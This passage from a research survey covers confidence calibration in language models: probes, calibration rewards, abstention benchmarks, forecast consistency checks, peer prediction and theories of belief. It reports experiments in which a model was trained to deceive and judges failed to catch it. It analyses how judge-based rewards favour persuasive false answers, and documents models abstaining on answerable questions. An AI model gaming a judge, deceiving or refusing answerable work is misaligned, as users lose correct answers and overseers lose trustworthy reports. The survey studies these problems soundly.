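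*Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) describes a related method whose intervention depends on a probe that distinguishes wrong confident answers from correct confident ones. The probe reads activations between the answer and the confidence field, and the intervention changes only later layers so that it doesn't distort the probe's input.

### What outcome training changes inside a model

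Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model with the RLCR reward and compared its internals before and after training. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. In a separate test on five datasets, the share of wrong answers given with more than 50% confidence fell from 88.5% to 3.2%.

Training changed the model's word probabilities mainly at the digit of the confidence number and left those for the reasoning almost unchanged. To see where in the network the number formed, Guo and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. The original model ended with most of the probability on high digits whether its answer was right or wrong. After training, the late layers shifted probability towards low digits for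 many wrong answers.

They also used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two models arrange the same inputs in a similar pattern, with 1 meaning an identical pattern. CKA stayed close to 1 at every layer. But when they trained a model to insert a warning marker at doubtful steps in its reasoning, the late layers diverged increasingly from the original.

Guo and colleagues infer that calibration training acts on a "late-stage mapping", which turns a signal already in the model into a number. The evidence fits this, but it doesn't identify the signal. A model that had only learned its success rate for each topic would probably produce the same results, since the original model already represents what a question is about and training would only have to change the link from topic to number. CKA compares overall patterns, so it could also miss a small new component that matters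 only for confidence.

### A failed attempt to teach self-consistency

Repeated sampling might supply a confidence target without a probe. Cacioli (2026) tested this on Gemma 3 4B in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, registering the design and decision rules in advance. Gemma answered each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times, and the target confidence ranged from 5% if no answer was right to 95% if all were. Cacioli then trained Gemma to give its most frequent answer with that confidence.

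The registered plan kept only the 1,107 questions on which the most frequent answer was right, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. Training on these questions lowered AUROC from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the registered rule for such a result was to stop. The filter had removed nearly all the examples with low confidence, so the model could do well in training by stating 95% every time.

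Cacioli then restored the other 893 questions, which was not in the plan. AUROC rose to 0.774. It was 0.501 in a control that shuffled the same targets among the questions, so the model had learned more than a new format. But accuracy was still only 49.7%, and the model stated almost no confidence values except 5% and 95%. Answers stated with 5% confidence were right 22.3% of the time, and those with 95% were right 77.1%, which gives an ECE of about 0.18. The model used mostly two values because of its training data, in which Gemma got 85% of the questions either always right or always wrong.

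On MMLU, which was not part of the training, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616 and accuracy from 54.2% to 77.4%. An accuracy gain this large from training on 2,000 trivia questions probably reflects the change in answer format, which Cacioli lists as one possible cause.

The paper's targets count how many of the sampled answers are right, which requires knowing the right answer. Self-consistency usually means how often the samples agree, so the targets are not pure self-consistency, despite the paper's title. The ten-sample signal had an AUROC of 0.999 because it predicts whether an answer is right from how often the same model was right on the same question.

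### Probes learn from outcomes too

All the correctness probes described here, including Kale's and the one Sarfati and colleagues fitted to EF-8B, learned from answers marked right or wrong. A model trained with a proper scoring rule learns from the same kind of label, so its stated confidence could agree with a probe even if the two reach their estimates in different ways. For example, two estimates that each correlate 0.9 with a question's true accuracy, and are otherwise unrelated, will correlate 0.81 with each other.

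Agreement between stated confidence and the probe is weak evidence that they share a source, because Xi and colleagues also found it after training that didn't use the probe. After Probe-SD, Qwen's stated confidence on TriviaQA correlated 0.913 with the probe. The correlation was still 0.872 after training on how often samples agreed, and 0.767 after training to repeat the original model's overconfident numbers. The correlations differed more on SimpleQA, at 0.762, 0.642 and 0.468, so agreement on unfamiliar questions is somewhat better evidence.

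One control makes it less likely that the probe relies only on information in the text. Xi and colleagues fitted the same kind of predictor to four visible features of each response: its length, the number of hesitations, the stated confidence and the probability of the answer's tokens. This predictor's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.858, compared with 0.948 for the probe. But these features capture only a little of what a reader could learn from the question and reasoning.

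Training on agreement between samples avoids the circularity because it uses no correctness labels. It cut Qwen's off-distribution ECE from 0.542 to 0.236, about as much as training on the share of right answers did. On Ministral it did better, with an ECE of 0.169 against 0.251. How much a model's answers vary between samples therefore carries information about its accuracy, and training can teach the model to state some of that information in a single response.

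But agreement among sampled answers is a limited measure of uncertainty. It depends on the sampling temperature, and the samples don't show which temperature gives the right probabilities. Agreement is high when the model consistently makes the same mistake, and it can also be much too low. On the 13.4% of TriviaQA test questions where the probe's score was far above the rate of agreement, that rate was 0.38 below the model's accuracy. Agreement also describes only the model's outputs, so it doesn't show which internal state produces the stated confidence.

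Interventions on activations can show, without correctness labels, that a model's internal signals affect its stated confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) replaced Gemma's activations at the line break just after its answer with their average over many questions, which disrupted the confidence it stated. Activations at that point also explained variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. Stated confidence therefore depends partly on information the model has stored by the time it finishes answering. Miao and Ungar's steering vector, also built without correctness labels, supports a causal link as well.

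Neither intervention shows that the internal state behind the number tracks correctness. Miao and Ungar found it nearly unrelated to accuracy, and Kumaran's experiments linked it more closely to the model's willingness to commit. Both studies used models without calibration training. Such training might change that state or make the number depend on one that tracks correctness better. Guo and colleagues changed activations in trained models, and their results suggest that the signal at the position of the confidence number forms earlier in the response. However, they changed activations at only one token and call the evidence suggestive. A stronger test would alter the activations that carry information about accuracy, both before and after training with a proper scoring rule, and measure whether the stated number responds more strongly after training.

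## Questions with no answer to score against

Nearly every method described so far depends on answers that someone could mark right or wrong. For many questions people ask a language model, no such marking is available. The reasons vary, and they affect what calibrated confidence would mean.

### Why the outcome is missing

Some questions resolve too late to provide a reward for training. The answer to "Will the average sea level in 2100 be at least half a metre higher than in 2000?" is 74 years away, though calibration means the same for this question as for one about tomorrow's weather.

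Other questions already have an answer, but nobody has a trustworthy way to check it. For example, a model might write a 300-page proof or report that a large program has no security flaws. Each proof is either valid or not, so a stated confidence of 70% could match the share of such proofs that are valid, but nobody can reliably count the valid ones.

A counterfactual question asks about something that never happened, such as whether the First World War would have started if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived his visit to Sarajevo. For some counterfactual questions, a measured rate can substitute for the missing outcome. Nobody can observe whether a particular patient would have recovered without a drug, but a randomized trial shows how often similar patients recover on a placebo, and a model can be calibrated about that rate. No trial can provide such a rate for the outbreak of the war.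 Xu and colleagues define a question about a future event partly by its resolution criterion and date, and their survey of forecasting systems leaves out retrospective causal questions.

Ill-defined questions lack a resolution criterion too. "Were the 1990s a good decade for Europe?" has no answer until someone decides what counts as good. A stated 70% could mean that the answer is "yes" under 70% of the reasonable definitions, but then people would have to agree on a list of definitions and how to weight them.

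For a question of value, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat, the meaning of calibration depends on whether moral facts exist, which philosophers dispute. If they do, calibration keeps its ordinary meaning, and the difficulty is again that there is no way to check the answer. If they don't, the model's stated confidence has no frequency of correct answers to match. A developer could instead ask what share of adults would call eating meat wrong, which a survey can measure, but a model trained on survey results would be calibrated about public opinion, not about whether the majority is right.

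### Prompts that leave out necessary information

Some prompts can't be answered because a detail is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who says the vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A model could honestly reply "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or guess 100 mg with a confidence near 0%. Tan and colleagues describe this choice and leave it to future research.

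How the grading program treats abstentions determines which reply a model learns to give. If the program marks "not enough information" as correct, RLCR gives that reply a reward of 1 at full confidence, while a guess that is almost certainly wrong gets almost no reward. If the program marks every abstention wrong, an abstention gets a reward of at most 0.

Marking "Not enough information" as correct on unanswerable prompts gives the model a strong incentive to notice missing information, but it can also encourage too much abstention. Suppose 30% of a set of hard prompts are unanswerable, the model can't tell which, and it would get 30% of the answerable ones right. Abstaining is then right 30% of the time, and attempting an answer is right 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of the time. The expected RLCR rewards are 0.09 and 0.044, so the model does best by abstaining on every prompt, including the 70% that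 have an answer. A developer could avoid this by asking for two numbers: the chance that the prompt has an answer, and the chance that the model's answer is right if it does.

Kirichenko and colleagues' benchmark combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. It covers missing details, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions and questions whose answer nobody knows. The researchers made some of the prompts by deleting the background from ordinary mathematics and science problems. A language model judges whether each response abstains. Expressing uncertainty counts as abstaining, so a heavily hedged guess can pass as well as a firm "not enough information". Kirichenko and colleagues found that the judge was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample, although *TIAR* (2026), which trains models to abstain and tests them on the benchmark, gives the figure as 82.3%.

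The original results are for models from 2024 and early 2025. Models abstained on nearly all the unanswerable questions in one dataset but on almost none in MediQ, a set of medical questions. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters did about equally well. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary versions they were built from, even on mathematics. Their reasoning often included doubts that were missing from their final answers.

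Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, whose developers published a version from each stage of training, and found that the RLVR stage reduced abstention. This result fits the argument that a reward of 1 or 0 encourages guessing, but it doesn't show how RLCR would affect abstention, because Tülu's reward didn't depend on confidence.

Later work supports the finding about reasoning models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared six reasoning models with their ordinary versions. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining than the ordinary versions, relative to how well each answered answerable questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

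Tests of current models on other questions also find models abstaining when they should answer. *EarthRecord* (2026) asks models to identify how land has changed using satellite images. On questions with insufficient evidence, ten models each abstained in at least 30 of 36 runs, while Gemini 3 Flash abstained in only 5. But GPT-6 Astra also abstained in 38.8% of its runs on questions about what the images show, where abstaining was wrong. It declined 25 of these questions on all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time.

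*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight current models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the right option was present, the models' abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63%. Replacing the right option with a wrong one raised the rate by only 5 percentage points on average. Most of the abstention in this test therefore reflected each model's general tendency to abstain rather than detection of the missing answer.

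### Checking whether forecasts fit together

A developer can label a prompt as unanswerable, but can't yet label a forecast about 2100 as right or wrong. The developer can instead check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other. If a model gives a probability of 0.7 to an event and 0.5 to its not happening, at least one number must be wrong, because they add up to 1.2 instead of 1. Suppose the model bought a ticket on each outcome at those prices, with the correct ticket paying $1. A trader could sell it both tickets for $1.20, pay out $1 whatever happened, and keep 20 cents.

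Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a score. They calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee against a market whose prices are the model's forecasts and whose payments follow the log score. For a forecast x that an event will happen and a forecast y that it won't, the profit is

−2 ln(√(x(1 − y)) + √((1 − x)y)).

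This is zero when x and y add up to 1. For 0.7 and 0.5 it is about 0.043, well above the researchers' failure threshold of 0.01. One of their ten kinds of check requires the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, to equal the chance of both.

Making the two forecasts coherent always helps a little. If a model gives 0.7 to an event and 0.5 to its not happening, changing these to 0.6 and 0.4 lowers their combined Brier score by 0.02 whether or not the event happens. But coherent forecasts can still be very bad. A model that gives 0.9 to an event and 0.1 to its not happening always passes the check, yet its combined Brier score is 1.62 if the event doesn't happen. RLCR's confidence sums have the same limitation.

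Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight models from 2024, using questions with known outcomes to compare inconsistency with Brier scores. They left out forecasters that did worse than always stating 50%. Inconsistency on the conditional check described above correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For the check on an event and its negation, the correlations were 0.60 on the forecasting-site questions and −0.36 on the news questions. Part of the relationship probably reflects general ability, since error rates on a college exam benchmark also correlated with the Brier scores on the two sets, at 0.55 and 0.38.

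These correlations don't show that making a model more coherent improves its forecasts. When the researchers adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to agree with its forecasts on related questions, the adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks or when scored against actual outcomes. A model could also learn shortcuts that pass some checks. Stating 50% for everything satisfies the negation check and the check that rephrased questions get the same forecast, but it fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. Adding more kinds of check rules out more of these shortcuts, but even a perfectly coherent model can make inaccurate forecasts.

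### Market prices and later forecasts

Market prices contain information from outside the model. A developer can use the current price m as the label and reward the model's forecast q with −(q − m)². The forecast with the highest expected reward is the expected price given the model's information. If the market is calibrated and the traders have all of that information, this expected price equals the event's probability given the model's information, so the price can replace the outcome as the label. The price is also much less noisy than a single outcome.

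But a model trained on prices also learns the market's errors. If prices for some kind of event are 5 points too high, its forecasts will be 5 points too high as well. If the model finds evidence that traders have missed, and that evidence raises the chance from 60% to 80%, the reward is still highest for a forecast of 60%. Training on prices therefore discourages the model from using information the market lacks.

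Prediction market prices may be least reliable for distant events. A trader who is certain that something will happen in 30 years can buy a share for 90 cents and collect $1 when it does, but that return is only about 0.35% a year. Few people would tie up money to correct such a price. Ordinary prediction markets also need an outcome to determine who gets paid, so they offer little help with counterfactual questions and questions of value.

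A later forecast can also substitute for the answer. Next year, a model will have more evidence about the year 2100, so its forecast then could serve as the label for this year's. If a forecaster that uses evidence properly expected its forecast to rise or fall on average, it would already have adjusted it. The best forecast now is therefore the average of the forecasts it might make next year, weighted by how likely each one is.

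This works if the sequence ends in an outcome. Scoring the last forecast against the outcome corrects that forecast, which is then used to correct the one before it, and so on. Without an outcome, a model that states 90% every year matches its labels perfectly, whatever the event's real chance.

### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

When no outcome will ever arrive, a developer can compare answers from several models or people. Paying them simply for agreeing would encourage everyone to give the most popular answer. Peer prediction instead pays for an answer that helps predict what someone else will say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models with the score

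ln P(t given s) − ln P(t),

where s is the answer being scored and t is another participant's answer. P is the probability that a separate model, called the expert, gives to t. Suppose the expert puts a 50% chance on the other participant calling a proof valid, and raises this to 80% after reading the scored answer. If the other participant does call it valid, the scored answer earns ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. If not, it earns ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92.

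The method assumes that the participants and the expert start with the same probabilities for what everyone will answer (a shared prior). Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by being dishonest if everyone else is honest, and no other equilibrium gives a higher average score. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for participants with different priors, but it requires many participants and experts drawn from the same population.

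Some other equilibria, though, are uninformative. If everyone calls every proof valid, the answers carry no information and everyone earns 0. One participant who starts answering honestly still earns 0, because an honest answer doesn't help predict answers that are always the same. There is also a misleading equilibrium in which everyone swaps "valid" and "invalid". Once the expert has learned about the swap, the swapped answers predict each other as well as honest ones do, so they earn as much.

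The original form of peer prediction required whoever ran it to know the shared prior. Drazen Prelec removed this requirement in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each respondent answers the question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns

ln(share who gave it / average share predicted for it),

where the average is a geometric mean. Respondents also earn a log score for their predictions. Answers that are more common than people expected therefore earn the most.

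Suppose 60% of respondents answer "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and respondents predicted, on average, that 75% would. "Yes" scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22 and "no" scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. The capital is Harrisburg, so the right answer scores higher even though most people chose the wrong one. People who know the capital is Harrisburg can guess that many others don't, which lowers the predicted share for "no". MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* page lists projects that apply the method to medical diagnosis, chess, judgments of art and political forecasting.

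Prelec's result also assumes that respondents share a prior, that there are many of them, and that those who give the same answer have the same evidence. The scoring method has uninformative equilibria too. If everyone tosses a coin to choose an answer and predicts an even split, both answers score ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, and nobody gains by being the only one to answer honestly.

Even when honest answers score highest, both methods reward respondents for saying what they think, which may be false. This is a serious limitation for language models, because models trained on much of the same text are likely to share mistakes.

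Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on 37,079 questions with known answers, which they used only to measure accuracy. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B to deceive, using 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with higher peer prediction scores. The second step restored most of the accuracy lost in the first, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Using a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

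The scores were much less useful in some subjects than in others. The correlation between a subject's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. In another test with four participants, deceptive answers were rewarded more than honest ones when at least half the participants were deceptive, though a smaller expert was less susceptible to this.

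The correlation between score and correctness also depends on the choice of expert. Across individual answers, it was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 with one of 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the expert by testing several on questions with known answers. A developer would then have to assume that the best expert on those questions is also the best on questions whose answers nobody knows.

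These experiments rewarded answers, not stated confidence. A developer could use other models' answers as labels for a proper scoring rule, but the model would then learn to state the probability that other models agree with it, which can be high when they all make the same mistake.

### Labels from a judge

The most direct substitute for an outcome is a judgment from a person or another model on whether the answer is right. Suppose half of a model's answers are true and it can't tell which. The judge approves every true answer and 60% of the false ones, so it approves 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80% of them. If the Brier score is based on the judge's verdicts, the model minimizes its average loss by stating 80% confidence, which gives a loss of 0.16. Stating the honest 50% gives an average loss of 0.25. A developer who measured calibration with the same verdicts would find the model that states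 80% perfectly calibrated.

More generally, suppose a judge approves a share s of true answers and a share f of false ones. For an answer with probability p of being true, the best confidence to state is

ps + (1 − p)f.

With this judge, the formula becomes 0.6 + 0.4p, so the best-scoring confidence is 60% even for an answer the model is certain is false. A judge that makes mistakes in both directions also causes underconfidence. If it approves 80% of true answers and 20% of false ones, the best-scoring confidence for a certainly true answer is only 80%.

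If the judge's error rates are the same for every answer and the developer knows them, the developer can convert the stated number back into p. But measuring the rates requires knowing which answers are true, and the rates will probably differ between subjects. Suppose the judge misses 60% of the errors in difficult proofs but catches every error in simple arithmetic. A proof with a 50% chance of being valid gets a confidence of 80%, while a calculation with a 70% chance of being right gets 70%. The answer less likely to be right gets the higher confidence, so the judge's mistakes damage discrimination as well as calibration.

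The incentives are worse when the model is also learning which answers to give. If a judge's verdicts are the labels, an answer's expected RLCR reward at the best stated confidence is the square of the probability that the judge approves it. An answer approved 80% of the time has an expected reward of 0.64, while a false answer persuasive enough to be approved 95% of the time has an expected reward of 0.90. RLCR therefore favors the answer most likely to convince the judge, instead of the one most likely to be true, as it normally would.

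Qiu and colleagues found that model judges did worse than chance at telling honest from deceptive answers when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. A better judge reduces the problem, but nobody can measure how often deceptive answers fool it on questions beyond its ability. Tan and colleagues point out that even ordinary grading has some of this problem, because a grader's mistakes can affect the confidence the model learns.

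### Does calibration carry over?

A developer could avoid all these substitutes by training only on questions with reliable outcomes and hoping that calibration extends to the rest. The training reward can't ensure that it does, because a model that states 95% on anything unlike its training questions can get as much reward as one that is calibrated everywhere. A direct test can't distinguish the two models on uncheckable questions either, because measuring calibration requires outcomes.

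Researchers can only use proxies for these questions. One is to keep the answers for a whole subject out of training and use them only for testing. The off-distribution tests described earlier do this, with mixed results.

Much of the error in those tests came from confidence being too high or too low overall. A developer can correct this on a checkable subject with a sample of marked answers, but on an uncheckable subject nobody knows how far to adjust the confidence or in which direction. Stated confidence may still help a user decide which answers to examine first, since discrimination often carried over better than calibration did, but it is also an assumption that this holds for uncheckable subjects.

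Researchers can record a model's forecasts on questions that have no answer yet and score them when the answers arrive. Paleka and colleagues wrote questions that resolve by 2028 and built 3,000 consistency checks from them. Researchers can check only whether the forecasts are coherent until the questions resolve, when they can compare the same forecasts with outcomes. A quicker test would ask an old model about events from the years after its training text ends. This would test calibration over long periods without the wait, as long as no later information leaked in.

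Researchers can imitate the case where no trusted checker exists with an easy-to-hard test, in which they train a model on problems that an ordinary checker can mark and test it on problems that only experts can mark. RLCR's overconfidence on SimpleQA, which was much harder than its training questions, gives some reason for concern, but SimpleQA also differs from those questions in subject and format. A cleaner test would keep subject and format the same and change only the difficulty.

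All of these proxies use questions that someone can eventually check, and models may make different kinds of mistakes on questions that no one can. When experts have corrected a mistake, a model may have read the correction. But if every expert makes the same mistake, the model has probably only seen it stated as fact, which could make the model confident in it. Good results on the proxies would therefore be fairly strong evidence of calibration on questions that merely resolve late, and weaker evidence of calibration on questions that no expert can check.

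For counterfactual questions and questions of value, the proxies may not apply at all. If there is no fact about whether eating meat is wrong, a model that states 80% confidence that it is can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. Whether the model could still be reporting a belief then depends on what a belief is.

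## What a theory of belief would add

Papers on calibration training often describe models as if they have beliefs. Bani-Harouni and colleagues call the number a model writes its "subjective probability" of being right. They train the model to make this number match a "true epistemic probability", meaning the chance of being right given the model's internal knowledge state. Damani and colleagues write that a predictor may have "subjective uncertainty". Neither paper explains what would make these descriptions true of a language model.

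### What the theorems assume

The proofs don't depend on these descriptions. Theorem 1 in the RLCR paper assumes only that each answer has some probability p of being right. Bani-Harouni and colleagues' Proposition 1 is the standard proof that the log score is proper, and it would also work if p were the chance of rain. Both results give the best number to write for a given chance of success, and a program that looked up its success rate for each topic in a table could write that number.

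The phrase "given the model's internal knowledge state" also needs a definition. A model's activations encode the question and answer almost completely, and given all that information the answer is either right or wrong, so p would be 0 or 1. To get a probability such as 0.7, someone has to decide which part of the internal state counts as knowledge, since the theorems don't specify it, and then take the success rate over all answers for which that part is the same.

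Using a score to learn what someone believes also differs from using it to train a model. Suppose a forecaster gives each of a group of events a 90% chance, but only half of them happen. She expects an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.09 if she states 90% and 0.25 if she states 50%, so she has a reason to be honest. Her actual average would be 0.41 for stating 90% and 0.25 for stating 50%. Reinforcement learning bases the reward on actual outcomes, so if a model had an internal belief of 90% in these events, it would get a higher reward for stating 50% than for honestly stating 90%. Training might lower the belief as well as the stated number, but the reward would be the same if it lowered only the stated number.

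Whether that matters depends on what a belief is, which philosophers disagree about. Two cases help to compare their accounts. In the first, a forecasting model states 93% while a probe of its activations gives 70%, a simplified version of the disagreement Sarfati and colleagues found in EF-8B. The second is the question of whether the First World War would have started without the assassination in Sarajevo.

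### Belief as what a scored report reveals

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti defined degrees of belief by what people do under specified conditions. In one version, a person's probability for an event is the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. The weakness of this version is that someone who expects the other party to buy can gain by naming a higher price. In de Finetti's other version, there is no opponent, and the person names a number and receives a penalty equal to its squared distance from the outcome, which is the Brier score.

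Leonard Savage's 1971 paper on elicitation studied scoring rules in general. According to Sono (2006), *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, it grew out of at least ten years of discussion with de Finetti. The first nine of its ten sections are mathematical, and the last deals with practical matters. Savage's wider theory starts from preferences. If a person's choices between acts are consistent in certain ways, the person can be described as maximizing expected utility with one particular set of probabilities.

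On this operational view, a forecaster that states 93% under a proper score has a 93% degree of belief. The probe is just another predictor, even if it is more accurate, so there is no gap between belief and report to explain. The view may not apply to EF-8B, which apparently wasn't trained with a proper score. Nobody can ever settle the bet or calculate the score for the war question, so no stated probability can score better than any other, and the view doesn't assign the forecaster a degree of belief about it.

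The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that accounts of this kind fail. Behaviour can misrepresent a belief, for example when someone refuses a good bet because they dislike gambling. People can also have beliefs without the preferences that would reveal them, like Eriksson and Hájek's Zen monk, who is indifferent between all outcomes but still thinks some are more likely than others. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* shows a related problem with scores. Some people give a 10% chance more than 10% weight when they make decisions. Under a proper score, such a person does best by their own standards to report the inflated weight instead of their belief.

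Eriksson and Hájek conclude that degree of belief should be a primitive concept, one that a theory uses without defining it in simpler terms. On this view, a forecaster's statement could differ from its belief, and it would make sense to ask whether the forecaster has a belief about the war. But a developer would still have no way to measure that belief or to tell whether the model has any beliefs.

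*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) objects to using scores on language models for a more practical reason. A researcher can pay a person $1 minus their Brier score, but a model can't receive the money and might not care about it. This is a good objection to offering payment in a prompt, but it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which changes the model's parameters whether or not the model wants a reward. Reinforcement learning still doesn't fit Savage's account, because there the person already has a probability and the score only gives them a reason to reveal it.

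### Belief as an internal state that meets standards

Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for beliefs inside the model, where researchers can read and change every number. They call an internal state belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

To test accuracy, a researcher decodes the state, for example with a probe, on questions whose answers the model should know, and checks that the decoded values are mostly right. If the values are degrees of belief, Herrmann and Levinstein would judge them with a strictly proper scoring rule. They want beliefs to be accurate because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs so well.

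Coherence requires the decoded values to approximately obey the laws of probability and to stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. The decoding must also work for combined sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects. This standard is partly practical, since researchers could learn little about new sentences from a state they had to decode differently for every sentence.

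Use requires the model to rely on an internal state when it produces its output. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If a researcher shifted its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommended a newspaper instead, that would be evidence that the model was using the state as a belief.

Probes have often failed such tests. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann examined probes that other researchers had trained to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true. One kind was over 80% accurate on a dataset of common facts. On negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy dropped to 40–60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. A second kind, trained to give consistent values to a statement and its negation, was also fragile.

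They attribute this to the many properties that coincide with truth in a typical dataset. A probe might instead detect whether most Westerners believe a statement, or whether it is easy to verify online. These properties can also be coherent, so a coherence test doesn't rule them out. The probes used in calibration research could likewise detect whether the grading program will accept an answer.

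By these standards, the evidence doesn't show that EF-8B believes the probe's number. The probe's higher calibration error on unfamiliar questions counts against uniformity, and Sarfati and colleagues don't report whether its estimates for incompatible answers add up to at most 1. They changed the evidence in the prompt, but testing use would require changing the model's internal state directly.

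The forecaster might also sincerely believe its 93%. A brain scan could show that a driver is drowsy and likely to make a mistake, even if the driver feels confident. Similarly, a probe trained on outcomes will pick up anything in the activations that predicts errors, including signals the model never uses. If the model's belief is overconfident, the most accurate decoding won't match it, so accuracy is a poor guide to what the model believes. Of the four standards, use is therefore the most important for calibration research.

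The representational view does allow a belief about the war. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a uniform representation would let researchers read a model's beliefs on questions whose answers nobody knows. Researchers can also test coherence on such questions. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model's probabilities for even and odd should add up to 1. However, researchers can check whether a decoding is accurate only on questions with known answers, so they would have to assume that it still works on the war question.

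### Belief as what best explains behaviour

On the interpretive view, associated with the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis, a person's beliefs and desires are the ones that make the best overall sense of what the person says and does. Davidson held that an interpreter must start by assuming that the person's beliefs are mostly true. In Lewis's version, the interpreter also expects the person to make the mistakes we would have made with the same evidence and training. Daniel Dennett extended this approach to machines, arguing that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs to it.

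An interpreter would consider the forecaster's behaviour as well as its stated 93%. Suppose the model can search for more articles before answering. If it searches about as much and abstains about as often when it states 93% as when it states 70%, a belief of 70% may explain its behaviour better than a belief of 93%. The probe's estimate would matter only if it helped predict these choices. Kumaran's finding that stated confidence tracks a model's willingness to commit fits this view well, since a belief can guide behaviour and still be badly calibrated.

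The model could also have a belief about the war if its answers to related questions fit together. For example, a model that gives the war a 70% chance without the assassination should not say elsewhere that Europe's alliances made war inevitable. But a language model will argue either side if asked, so an interpreter has to decide which conversations show what the model believes and which show it playing a role.

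Herrmann and Levinstein put little weight on behaviour because, in 2024, they saw language models as systems that only output text and do no long-term planning. That reason is weaker now. AlphaBet, for example, decides what to search for, which articles to read and when to stop, so an interpreter would have many more choices to explain.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, also discuss whether beliefs best explain what models do. They treat degrees of belief as real mental states that help cause behaviour, so a good explanation is only evidence that the state exists. Interpretivists, by contrast, think that having a belief consists in behaving in ways that attributing the belief explains well.

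Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have degrees of belief, but they find the evidence inconclusive. A model that navigates a simulated room from text may have degrees of confidence about where things are, or it may rely on statistical patterns in language. They add that information about truth in a model's activations could come from a state more like a desire than a belief, if the model's desires happened to correlate with what is true.

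Keeling and Street are also sceptical of the usual ways to measure a model's confidence. Since a model samples its words at random, the confidence it states in any one answer depends partly on chance. This is a good reason to distrust a single report, but a weaker objection to an average over many, or to methods like ConfTuner that compute the probability of every confidence level the model could state. Keeling and Street accept that repeated answers might reveal a degree of belief if the sampling settings don't distort them, but add that nobody has explained why the spread of answers should match the belief.

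Word probabilities have a different problem, because they apply to words while beliefs are about propositions. Suppose someone asks a model whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 50%, "yes" 10%, "No" 20%, "probably" 12% and unrelated words 8%. Counting only "Yes" gives a confidence of 50%, and adding "yes" makes it 60%. Dividing that 60% by the combined probability of "Yes", "yes" and "No" gives 75%, but this still ignores "probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim. There is no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of writing "probably" with a 60% chance of writing "Yes" or "yes". Rewording the question can also change all these figures.

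Training a model to write a percentage avoids this problem, because "75%" already expresses a degree of confidence. But Keeling and Street's distinction between measuring a model's confidence and merely eliciting a calibrated probability from it still applies. RLCR and Rewarding Doubt have elicited calibrated probabilities. To show that these also measure the model's confidence, researchers would need evidence that the probabilities depend on the right internal state.

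### Should training wait for a settled theory?

The case for training now is that it already makes stated confidence more useful. A doctor deciding which of a model's suggestions to check mainly needs to know how often similar suggestions are right. Keeling and Street acknowledge that, for this kind of use, it doesn't matter whether the stated confidence reflects an underlying belief. Waiting for a theory of belief could also take a very long time. Frank Ramsey was working on how to measure degrees of belief in 1926, and philosophers still disagree about what they are.

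Calibration training is also easy to automate, because it needs only questions, labels and a score. A program could propose a reward, train a model with it, calculate accuracy and the Brier score on new questions, and keep the changes that help. The program would not need a theory of belief to detect that standard GRPO damages forecasts, because the damage shows up in the Brier score. The AI platform that ran Sarfati and colleagues' experiments already does part of this kind of work.

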